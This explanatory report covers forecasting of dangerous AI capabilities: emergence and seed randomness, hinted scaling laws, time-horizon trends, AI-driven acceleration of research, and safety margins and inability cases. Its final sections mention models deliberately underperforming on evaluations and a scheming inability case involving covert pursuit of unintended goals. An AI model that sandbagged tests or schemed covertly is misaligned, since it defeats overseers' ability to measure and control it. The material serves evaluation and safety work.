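*U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a word-unscrambling test, edit distance separated easy questions from hard ones poorly and was not closely related to exact match. Even a perfect forecast of another continuous measure would have been too noisy to convert into the exact-match score.

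### Jumps that remain under smooth measures

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps in performance but not all of them. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested saved copies of models from different points in training on two multiple-choice exams. Accuracy began to rise once the training loss fell below a certain level. The probability the models gave to the right answer and the Brier score began to improve at the same point, although both measures are continuous.

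Chance explains some of the rest. A model starts training with random numbers, and a number called the seed determines which ones. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't see how a different seed would have changed the result. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models to add numbers, using 200 seeds for each size. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on numbers of 40 digits.

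Zhao, Qin and colleagues found that at many sizes, models split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not, with few in between. As size increased, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result, which someone training a single model would probably see, jumped. The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer.

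The same split appeared in a real language model, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, when 80 copies were each retrained after their last layers were reset. On a general-knowledge exam, some copies scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the required format, while others scored 25%, the level of guessing, or higher. All 80 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, retrained on the same data, reached about 25%. This is good evidence that learning to follow a format can depend on chance, but weaker evidence about harder skills.

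A later experiment confirmed the pattern in language models trained from scratch and suggested a mechanism. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, a set of public models with copies saved throughout training. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. Some of the smaller models never learned it. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average.

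In each successful run, the probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. At the same time, the model's attention heads, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on, settled into a useful pattern. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues copied the patterns of the 16 most important heads into the saved copy from just before the jump. This recovered most of the improvement, so those patterns were probably what the earlier copy lacked.

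These models are tiny by current standards and the tasks are simple. Nobody has trained a frontier model 200 times, so we don't know whether its dangerous abilities also appear by chance. Researchers also disagree about whether a jump should be called "emergence". Krakauer and colleagues would reserve the term for cases where the model has formed a simpler internal way of doing the task. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, adopt a similar standard and note that most of the 137 abilities in Wei and colleagues' list haven't been tested against it. An evaluator doesn't have to settle this question, because she needs to know only whether she could have predicted the ability.

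### What chance does to a forecast

Suppose that at the size a developer plans to train, 30% of random seeds produce a model that completes the task 90% of the time, and the other 70% produce one that never completes it. The average success rate is 27%, but a forecast of 27% would be wrong for every model the developer could train. A useful forecast would give both the chance that the model can do the task and its success rate if it can.

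Random variation can also make a gradual trend look like a jump. Suppose a model's chance of learning the task is 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 70% at five successive sizes. If the developer trains one model of each size, there is a 41% chance that the first four all fail to learn it. The fifth will then probably succeed, which will look like a sudden breakthrough.

Training more models with different random seeds reduces the uncertainty, but slowly. If ten models of one size all fail to learn the task, the zero-success upper bound on the chance that the next model of that size will learn it is still 26%. The evaluator must also extend the trend to the larger size, where the developer can afford to train only one model.

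None of this weakens a limit on a model she has already tested, but that limit doesn't apply to a new model the developer trains from the same design with a different seed.

### Forecasting through a smoother measure

When smaller models score zero on a test, the oldest workaround is to forecast a different measure. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 used pass rates on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. OpenAI measured how often smaller models solved each problem, took −ln of each pass rate, averaged the results, and fitted a power law relating that average to training compute. For example, if the average is 2 and each tenfold increase in compute cuts it by 40%, the typical pass rate rises from 14% to 30%, 49% and then 65% over three such increases.

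The forecast used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and came close to GPT-4's result on a group of fairly easy problems. But the method can't use a problem that the small models never solve, because their pass rate is zero and −ln(0) is infinite. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems, which matter most for setting an upper limit on the larger model's performance.

The same report describes a case where this kind of prediction failed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was wise, regardless of how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse as they got larger, so anyone extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it got nearly every question right.

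Another approach uses models that other people have trained. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) called their version observational scaling laws. They reduced the published benchmark scores of many public models to a few underlying factors, related those factors to training compute within each model family, and fitted an S-shaped curve from the factors to performance on the task of interest. Several abilities that others had called emergent followed the curve when it was fitted to weaker models and checked on stronger ones. The method avoids the cost of training new models, but it requires some models that already show the beginnings of the ability and assumes that the next model will resemble earlier ones.

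### Bringing the jump forward by training

Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on examples of the task, so that the jump in performance occurred in models that would otherwise have scored at chance. With more examples, it occurred in still smaller models. They measured this trend, then extended it back to estimate the model size at which the jump would occur without fine-tuning.

On four language and mathematics benchmarks, researchers could in some cases predict whether an ability would appear in models with up to four times the compute. If the next model will use ten times the compute, the prediction may come too late. Zhao and colleagues conclude from the experiment that a small model may have the capacity for an ability but see too few examples of it in ordinary training. Evaluators should therefore expect some abilities to appear when the training data changes, even if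 the model stays the same size.

### Giving small models hints

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) uses the most accurate recent method, which makes the test easier instead of changing the model or the score.

1. Take a test with worked solutions and create easier versions by revealing part of each solution. The hint level H is the share revealed. One version shows the first part of the solution, and another shows the whole solution with some words hidden.
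2. Measure each small model's accuracy at eleven hint levels, from no hint to the full solution.
3. Fit one S-shaped curve to all the results. Its input is β₁C + β₂H + β₃, where C is the logarithm of the training compute or the number of parameters. The curve also has an adjustable floor and ceiling.
4. Set H to zero and C to the size of the larger model, and read off the forecast.

The method works because hints and compute partly substitute for each other. If β₁ is 2 and β₂ is 10, revealing 20% of the solution helps as much as ten times the compute. A small model given 40% of the solution should therefore perform roughly as well as a model with 100 times its compute and no hints.

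Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues compared the forecasts with those of a standard law fitted to the same models' unhinted scores. The errors are in percentage points.

| Forecast | Error of standard law | Error of hinted law |
|---|---|---|
| Median over all families and tests | 21 | 4.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B on competition mathematics, from the two smallest models | 88.2 | 3.0 |
| Delphi on school mathematics, from models with a thousandth of the compute | 13 | under 3 |

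In the second row, the standard law predicted a score close to 100%, but the true score was 12%. The two small models had scored near zero, so their scores barely constrained the curve.

Ignoring chance also made forecasts less accurate for Delphi, a series of public models built for scaling experiments. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues used another kind of hint for these forecasts, adding a stronger model's preferences to the small model's choice of each token. The average error was 3.3 points with several seeds at most sizes, compared with 10.2 points with one seed at each size.

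The results are impressive but don't yet give the evaluator an upper limit. Half the forecasts missed by more than 4.3 points, and her threshold is a success rate of 1%, so a model forecast to score 0.5% could be well above the threshold. The main comparison also left out families in which even the largest model scored zero, on the ground that predicting zero is trivial. It shows how well the method estimates an ability that does appear, but gives little evidence of how often the method raises a false alarm. Of the five families, only Delphi used a single training recipe throughout.

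Hints could suit the practice network well. Van Adrichem and colleagues suggest replaying part of a successful run and letting the model finish it, much as the evaluator did when she started runs at step 12. She could start each smaller model at steps 4, 8, 12 and 16 and fit the same kind of curve. The researchers haven't tested this on agents, and she would need a successful run to replay, perhaps one by a human expert.

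### How often forecasts fail

Successful forecasts may overstate how predictable performance is, since researchers often choose tasks that scale well. Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 paper, also led by Lourie, which found that as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. On the others, scores jumped, fell or changed direction.

A flat average can also mislead. Berti and colleagues describe tasks on which easy and hard questions follow opposite trends as models grow. If accuracy rises from 40% to 50% on the easy half of a test and falls from 30% to 20% on the hard half, the average stays at 35%. An evaluator should plot the two halves separately to see these changes.

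Some predictions fail because the small models were carelessly trained. *Small-Scale Experiments* fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked them on one with 268 million. Success depended mostly on how thoroughly the researchers had searched for good training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each step. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations the law was rough, and with 256 it was accurate. Larger models were less sensitive to these settings, with the share of random combinations that came close to the best loss rising from 7.9% at 4 million parameters to 28.1% at 134 million.

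This is encouraging for forecasts of loss, although Lourie, Cho and colleagues warn that small errors compound over a long extrapolation. To predict capabilities from loss, they also assume, based on evidence, that models trained on the same data have the same capabilities if they have the same loss. Even if that holds, the next frontier model will have a lower loss than any existing model, so the evaluator has no model with the same loss to test. Developers also tend to change the training data from one model to the next.

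### When to trust a forecast

An evaluator can rely on a forecast for planning if she can answer yes to most of these questions, but for a decision about a threshold, she needs to answer yes to all of them.

- Do the smaller models succeed at least sometimes, either on the task itself or with hints? If every score is zero, the curve has nothing to hold it in place.
- Has the method already predicted a larger model correctly over as big an increase in compute? A success at four times the compute doesn't justify a forecast at 100 times.
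- Did the developer train several seeds at the smaller sizes, and does the forecast give the chance that the ability arrives as well as its level?
- Did the developer search properly for good training settings at every size?
- Will the new model use the same kind of data, architecture and later training as the models in the fit?
- Does the forecast concern the outcome that matters, such as completed attacks? If it concerns a smoother measure, has anyone checked the conversion on models outside the fit?
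- Is the usual error smaller than the distance to the threshold? With an error of 4 points, a forecast of 0.5% can't show that a model will stay below 1%, though a forecast of 40% is a good reason to prepare safeguards now.

Even with seven yes answers, she should test saved copies of the new model during training, because an ability may appear between one copy and the next.

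## Project progress over time when it may feed on itself

Evaluators can use smaller models to forecast the performance of a larger one only if the larger one is already planned. To say how long her limit will last, the evaluator also has to consider models that nobody has designed yet. Forecasters usually predict the performance of those models by extending a trend over time.

### How the doubling time drives a projection

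The trend people extend most often is METR's time horizon. If the horizon is h₀ today and doubles every T months, then after t months it will be

h = h₀ · 2^(t/T)

The table starts from 12 hours, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and applies the doubling times that METR has published since 2025.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
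| 7 months | METR's 2025 paper, models since 2019 | 39 hours | 129 hours |
| 196 days | January 2026, models since 2019 | 44 hours | 159 hours |
| 131 days | January 2026, models since 2023 | 83 hours | 571 hours |
| about 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 121 hours | 1,219 hours |
| 89 days | January 2026, models since 2024 | 206 hours | 3,534 hours |

The three January figures come from a single METR re-estimate and differ only in the year the data start. That choice alone changes the one-year projection by a factor of almost five. The doubling time of roughly 3.6 months from Kinniment and colleagues is longer than 89 days but still just over half the original seven months.

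METR's March correction has little effect on the doubling time. Even a 20% cut in recent time horizons removes only about a third of a doubling, so over two years of data it would lengthen the doubling time from 89 days to about 93.

An error in the starting level changes every later projection by the same factor. METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so after a year the 89-day trend gives 91 hours from the low end and 1,130 from the high end. An error in the doubling time compounds over time. Projections from the fastest and slowest trends in the table differ by a factor of 5 after one year and 27 after two.

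### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of about five hours, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted the longest horizon any model would have by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up recently, and put her 20th and 80th percentiles at about 15 and 40 hours.

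Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February. Its estimated horizon of 12 hours was still below her forecast, but the rise from 5 hours already covered more than half the doublings she had expected for the whole year. In March she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by December. The new guess implied a doubling time of less than three months, down from about five months under her January median.

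The 12-hour estimate was noisy and would be a poor reason by itself for so large a change. Cotra did not take it literally, and she also relied on the results for individual tasks. METR's suite had 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months.

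### A growth equation with feedback

A fixed doubling time assumes that progress does not change the speed of further progress. AI systems that help to build their successors could break that assumption. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, describe this feedback loop, which people call recursive self-improvement. A simple equation for it is

dA/dt = c · A^p

Here A is the level of capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and c is a constant. The exponent p determines how strongly the present level affects the speed. Under this equation, each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes four months.

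| Exponent p | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for three doublings | When the equation reaches infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41% longer | 17.7 months | never |
| 1 | the same | 12 months | never |
| 1.15 | 10% shorter | 10.8 months | after 40 months |
| 2 | 50% shorter | 7 months | after 8 months |

Growth is exponential when p is exactly 1. Below 1, doublings take longer and longer, and above 1, growth is faster than exponential.

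Two opposing effects determine p. Better AI systems get more research done per month, but each new improvement is usually harder to find. Suppose one doubling of capability lets a developer do 30% more research per month. If the next doubling needs 17% more research than the last, it will take 90% as long (1.17/1.30). If it needs 50% more, it will take 15% longer, even though the AI systems help just as much.

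The exponent p also depends on the measure. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) have risen roughly linearly during periods when time horizons grew exponentially. The same progress therefore has a p of about 0 on the index and about 1 on the time horizon, so a claim that progress is "faster than exponential" means little unless it names the measure.

### Why early data cannot show which kind of growth it is

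If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the first three take 4, 3.6 and 3.24 months. They total 10.8 months, compared with 12 at a constant pace. The five-week difference is easy to miss when developers release models at irregular intervals. The table projects both kinds of growth from a horizon of 12 hours.

| Time from start | Constant doubling time of 4 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
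|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 96 hours | 125 hours |
| 24 months | 768 hours | 4,980 hours |
| 36 months | 6,144 hours | about 45 million hours |
| 40 months | 12,288 hours | infinite |

After a year, the projections differ by a factor of 1.3, while the ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 alone differ by a factor of 12. By the time the gap between the projections is large enough to measure reliably, the faster curve is only about a year from reaching absurd values.

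The projection has to fail before month 40 because research takes time. Each doubling would take less than a month from about month 31, and less than a week by month 38. A developer can't build several generations of models, each with the help of the last, in the time one training run takes. Anthropic, one of the fastest developers, finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

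Work that AI systems can't do also slows the feedback loop. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects such tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' time, and that computing power may become a tighter constraint as other obstacles disappear. If AI systems did 80% of the work instantly, the remaining 20% would limit the speed-up to a factor of five.

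These limits show that the equation will fail, but not when. Growth could follow the faster curve for two years before slowing down, and by then the horizon would be more than six times as long as it would be at the constant pace.

A time horizon can also become infinite without the agent's capability becoming unlimited. Cotra points out that people can split a month-long project into pieces much more easily than a one-hour task. She compares a long software project to a school test with 100 questions, which is a set of 100 thirty-second tasks. If all long projects were like this, an agent that reliably completed 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might take two months.

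### Acceleration without feedback

A total's growth can speed up even when the growth of each part doesn't. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, gives an example from company revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so the total's growth sped up as Anthropic's share increased.

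A total can grow at an increasing rate even when each of its parts grows at a constant rate. If one company has revenue of 9 that triples every year, and another has revenue of 1 that grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. A capability score that averages fast-growing and slow-growing skills can speed up in the same way.

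A new training method can also speed up progress once, without any feedback loop. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight curves to four measures of capability. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a specific date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier data, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated.

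Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and an index of mathematics tests. Two straight lines described these three best, one for reasoning models, which reason in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. For time horizons, this means a switch from one exponential trend to a faster one, rather than growth that keeps speeding up.

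Several steadily accelerating curves fit individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three measures that did accelerate are mostly programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers can easily train models on the results.

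### METR's study of Anthropic

Capability scores alone can't show whether AI systems are causing the acceleration, so METR examined progress inside one developer. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times.

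METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's main published evidence for its estimate is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, on which the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

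Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The choice of models also matters because three of Anthropic's models had not been released. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the only change of pace was a single jump at Claude Mythos.

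METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also gave reasons why its estimate might be too high. The index measures tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

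Evidence from Anthropic's staff is harder to interpret. In informal polls, employees estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. If that code was as good and as concise as the older code, standard economic models imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him.

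Raising output per researcher speeds up progress by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power. If the pace of progress rose with the square root of research labour, for example, making it 1.7 times as fast would take 2.9 times as much labour.

Outsiders can't check the study's most important step. METR reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that revealing what drives the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster. An evaluator can therefore use the 1.9 as a measurement with a wide interval, but should treat the 80% as the opinion of well-informed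 people.

Even an exact doubling of the pace would fit more than one growth law. In the example where each doubling takes 10% less time, progress reaches twice its original speed at month 20. A one-off improvement in methods could also double the speed, which would then stay constant.

### OpenAI's research tasks and Ramez Naam's objection

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an update from November, estimates how often the company's agents completed tasks by themselves in its own research.

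| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

A curve like METR's, drawn through the two figures for each month, gives a rough time horizon for this work. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are less reliable because they extend the curve to much shorter tasks, but the same data can suggest fast or slow progress depending on the success rate chosen.

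In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam uses the 80% horizon to challenge METR's trend. He estimates this horizon at about 9 minutes for Google's internal work and 16 minutes for OpenAI's, after adjusting for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. The METR horizons estimated from ECI scores are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He attributes the gap to automatic scoring, which keeps messy tasks out of benchmarks. He finds that the gap is growing.

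Part of the gap exists because METR uses testers who are new to a project. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would still leave a three- or fourfold gap.

Changes in the mix of tasks could also hide progress. OpenAI warns that its staff may have given agents different work as the models improved, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Suppose agents succeed at 50% of routine tasks and 10% of hard ones, and 90% of their tasks are routine. The overall success rate is 46%. If the rates improve to 70% and 30%, but half the tasks are now hard, the overall rate rises only to 50%. The overall rate could also overstate progress if researchers learned to give agents only the work they do well.

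Agents with short horizons for independent work can still speed up research, because they can save a researcher time without finishing a job alone. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them. When OpenAI asked researchers what they would give up to keep their best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. This is a stated preference rather than a measurement, but it suggests that the agents are useful well beyond the tasks they complete alone.

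Naam's argument is strongest against the view that a 16-hour horizon means an AI system can be given two days of real work. It is less useful to an evaluator who needs an upper limit, because his figures describe everyday use. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. They do not establish how much of the acceleration came from AI.

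### A forecasting procedure

Since the data are consistent with several kinds of growth, the evaluator should fit several curves, including at least one that slows, one that is exponential and one that grows faster than exponentially. She can test each curve as Epoch AI did, on data later than the data she fitted it to. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a single observation or a short stretch of data would change which curve predicted best, and did not rule out any curve that could become the best predictor this way.

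She should then report the full range. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) does this for the arrival of a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would choose automated researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. Its forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Their full model with feedback, restricted to cases that match METR's study | February 2027 |
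| Extending the recent trend in AI research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extending staff estimates of their own productivity | mid-2028 |

The forecasts span well over a year, and even if the methods agreed, they would not independently confirm one another, because several rely on data from Anthropic. The spread also leaves out the chance that every model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model.

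Before new results arrive, the evaluator should write down what would count as acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had set its threshold in advance, at the point where its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. METR's figures still left room for argument. Overall progress had about doubled, but METR attributed less than a doubling to AI, and the interval extended well to either side of two. A clearer rule would name the index, the models, the baseline period and the cause. For example: "We will treat progress as accelerating if the whole 95% interval for public models' growth on the ECI, over the next 12 months, lies above 1.5 times the 2024–2025 rate."

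The rule should also allow enough time to distinguish the explanations that matter. Suppose progress has just reached twice its old speed, either because of a single improvement or because each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The two projected horizons would differ by a factor of about 1.5 after six months and a factor of 8 after a year.

Records of how developers do their research can give an earlier sign. Chan and colleagues recommend tracking how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, and how much of their research budgets companies spend on capital rather than staff. No single figure is enough, but several should change together if AI systems are taking over research.

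Finally, the evaluator should forecast only a few months ahead. Starting from a 12-hour horizon, a doubling time of 89 days gives 24 hours after three months, and one of seven months gives 16 hours. That gap is much smaller than the fivefold gap after a year. The constant 4-month doubling time and its accelerating version both give about 20 hours after three months, so she doesn't need to know which is right for a forecast that short.

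Her 20-step task shows how short the window may have to be. A system that gets 70% of steps right can complete 1.9 steps half the time, and one at her 1% limit can complete 3.0, an increase of about 0.63 of a doubling. If the number of steps grows as fast as METR's time horizon, a successor will reach her limit in about four and a half months at the slowest pace in the first table, and in eight weeks at the fastest.

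## Decide what to do when no upper limit can be shown

Even a forecast for the next three months needs a starting level, and for the most capable systems an evaluator may know only a lower bound. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability. The developer still has to decide whether to continue training, release the system or add safeguards.

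### Act well below the dangerous level

The simplest response is to keep a safety margin between the level at which the developer acts and the level it thinks dangerous. Suppose capability doubles every 4 months, and the developer tests every 6 months and needs 2 months to analyse the results. If a system is just below the action level at one test, the developer will not learn that a successor has passed it until 8 months later, by which time capability has quadrupled. If better elicitation would also have doubled the measured performance, the true level could be eight times the level first measured. The developer therefore has to act at an eighth of the dangerous level.

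In general, the margin is

M = G · 2^((I + A)/T)

Here G is the elicitation gap, I is the interval between tests, A is the time for analysis and T is the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Rise in 8 months | Margin needed with an elicitation gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2.2-fold | 4.4 |
| 4 months | 4-fold | 8 |
| 3 months | 6.3-fold | 12.7 |
| 2 months | 16-fold | 32 |

If the doubling time falls to three months and the developer keeps its eightfold margin, a system can reach the dangerous level on the day of the next test, two months before the results are ready. More frequent testing reduces the margin needed. With a four-month doubling time, tests every two months and one month of analysis, a 3.4-fold margin is enough. But if new safeguards take four months to build, the original eightfold margin has to double to sixteenfold.

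The evaluator can't apply these factors directly to her success rates, because small gains per step multiply. Suppose the developer considers a system dangerous if it completes the 20-step task half the time. By the chain formula, a system at an eighth of that level completes 2.5 steps half the time and the whole task in 0.4% of attempts. She would need about 770 straight failures to show that a system's success rate is lower than that. With a sixteenfold margin, she would need almost 200,000. Shorter stretches are much easier to test. A system at the eightfold action level completes five steps in a row 25% of the time, which she can measure to within about 5 points in 300 attempts.

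Google DeepMind has used a margin of this kind. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026) describes the "alert thresholds" in the company's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If a model stays below an alert threshold, the company assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will stay below the dangerous level. Barrett and colleagues point out that developers are trying to improve some of the underlying abilities because they also make products more useful. They want developers to state what observed behaviour would invalidate the assumption.

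A sudden jump in performance can exceed any safety margin based on a smooth trend. TechInformed reports that performance on a set of capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles solved by finding a hidden string, rose from 27% with OpenAI's GPT-5 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a few months later. A developer with an action level of 50% would have found the first model far below it and the second far above. OpenAI did not think the later model had reached its "High" level for cybersecurity, but it began planning as if each new model could.

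### Look for an easier ability that should come first

A precursor test looks for an ability that a system should acquire before the dangerous one. For example, a system will probably exploit known software flaws before it can find new ones. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the usual procedure. Evaluators work out how a future system could cause harm, choose the precursors, design tasks that measure them and try to get the current model to succeed. If the model succeeds, the developer stops until it has put sufficient precautions in place.

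The procedure assumes that the dangerous ability requires the precursor and that the gap between the two is large enough. Barnett and Thiergart think neither assumption can currently be rigorously justified. Both abilities might arise at once from a shared cause, or a system might find a way to cause the harm without the precursor.

Whether the precursor appears before the dangerous ability also depends on how much training compute increases between models. Suppose the dangerous ability takes ten times as much compute as the precursor. If each model uses four times the compute of the last, at least one will have the precursor without the dangerous ability. If the next model uses 15 times as much, both abilities may first appear in that model.

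Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, model how late evaluators would notice that a system had crossed a threshold. They place tests on a single scale of danger and give each part of the scale a sensitivity, r, which is higher where the tests are better. If r is constant and the system has gone a distance d beyond the threshold, the chance that no test has detected the crossing is

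e^(−r·d)

The illustrations use a scale from 0 to 10, with the threshold at 5. Sensitivities of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. The lag is how far past the threshold the system gets, on average, before a test detects the crossing.

| Tests above the threshold | Chance of never detecting the crossing | Average lag when detected |
|---|---|---|
| Strong throughout | almost 0 | 0.5 |
| Weak throughout | 8% | 1.5 |
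| Strong up to level 6, then almost none | 9% | just under 0.5 |
| Weak up to level 6, then almost none | 41% | 1.27 |

The average lag in the last row is misleading: it is shorter than with weak tests throughout only because it leaves out the crossings that nobody detects. The numbers are invented, and the model assumes that tests never raise a false alarm. Still, the model shows why precursor tests aren't enough by themselves. An evaluator who spends her whole budget on tests below the threshold may get an early warning and then miss the crossing. If she spends it all on tests far above the threshold, she may get no warning.

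### Argue from inability

A developer can also try to make a full safety case that a system is too weak to be dangerous, based on tests the system has failed. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how this might work for cyberattacks.

1. The top claim is that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. The developer divides attacks into familiar kinds, which it can test, and new kinds, which it has to watch for after release.
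2. For familiar attacks, it describes specific risks, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In one example, the system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer starts with the easiest attacks, because a system that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones.
3. It chooses safer tasks to stand in for each attack, such as capture-the-flag challenges, and sets pass marks based on how well people of different skill levels do.
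4. It runs the tests, then argues that the elicitation was adequate and that the system was not underperforming on purpose.

At each step, the developer also records "defeaters", which are reasons the argument might fail. This makes it easier for a critic to say which step she rejects.

The weakest premise is probably that a system which fails the substitute tasks would also fail at the real attack. It holds only if every route to the harm requires the abilities those tasks test, so one unforeseen route that doesn't would invalidate the argument. Goemans and colleagues suggest supporting the premise with expert opinion and experiments on people, but they assume without support that they have considered every relevant aspect of the tasks. To allow for hidden gains from better elicitation, they propose a conservative pass mark, which is another safety margin that a jump in capability can exceed.

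Small doubts add up over a long argument. Suppose a developer is 90% sure that it has found the relevant risks, 80% sure of the substitute tasks, 90% sure of the elicitation, 95% sure that the system was not underperforming and 95% sure of the scoring. If these doubts are independent, the chance that the whole argument holds is about 58%.

Google DeepMind published an inability case for Gemini 2.5 Pro on scheming, which is a model's covert pursuit of goals its developer does not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

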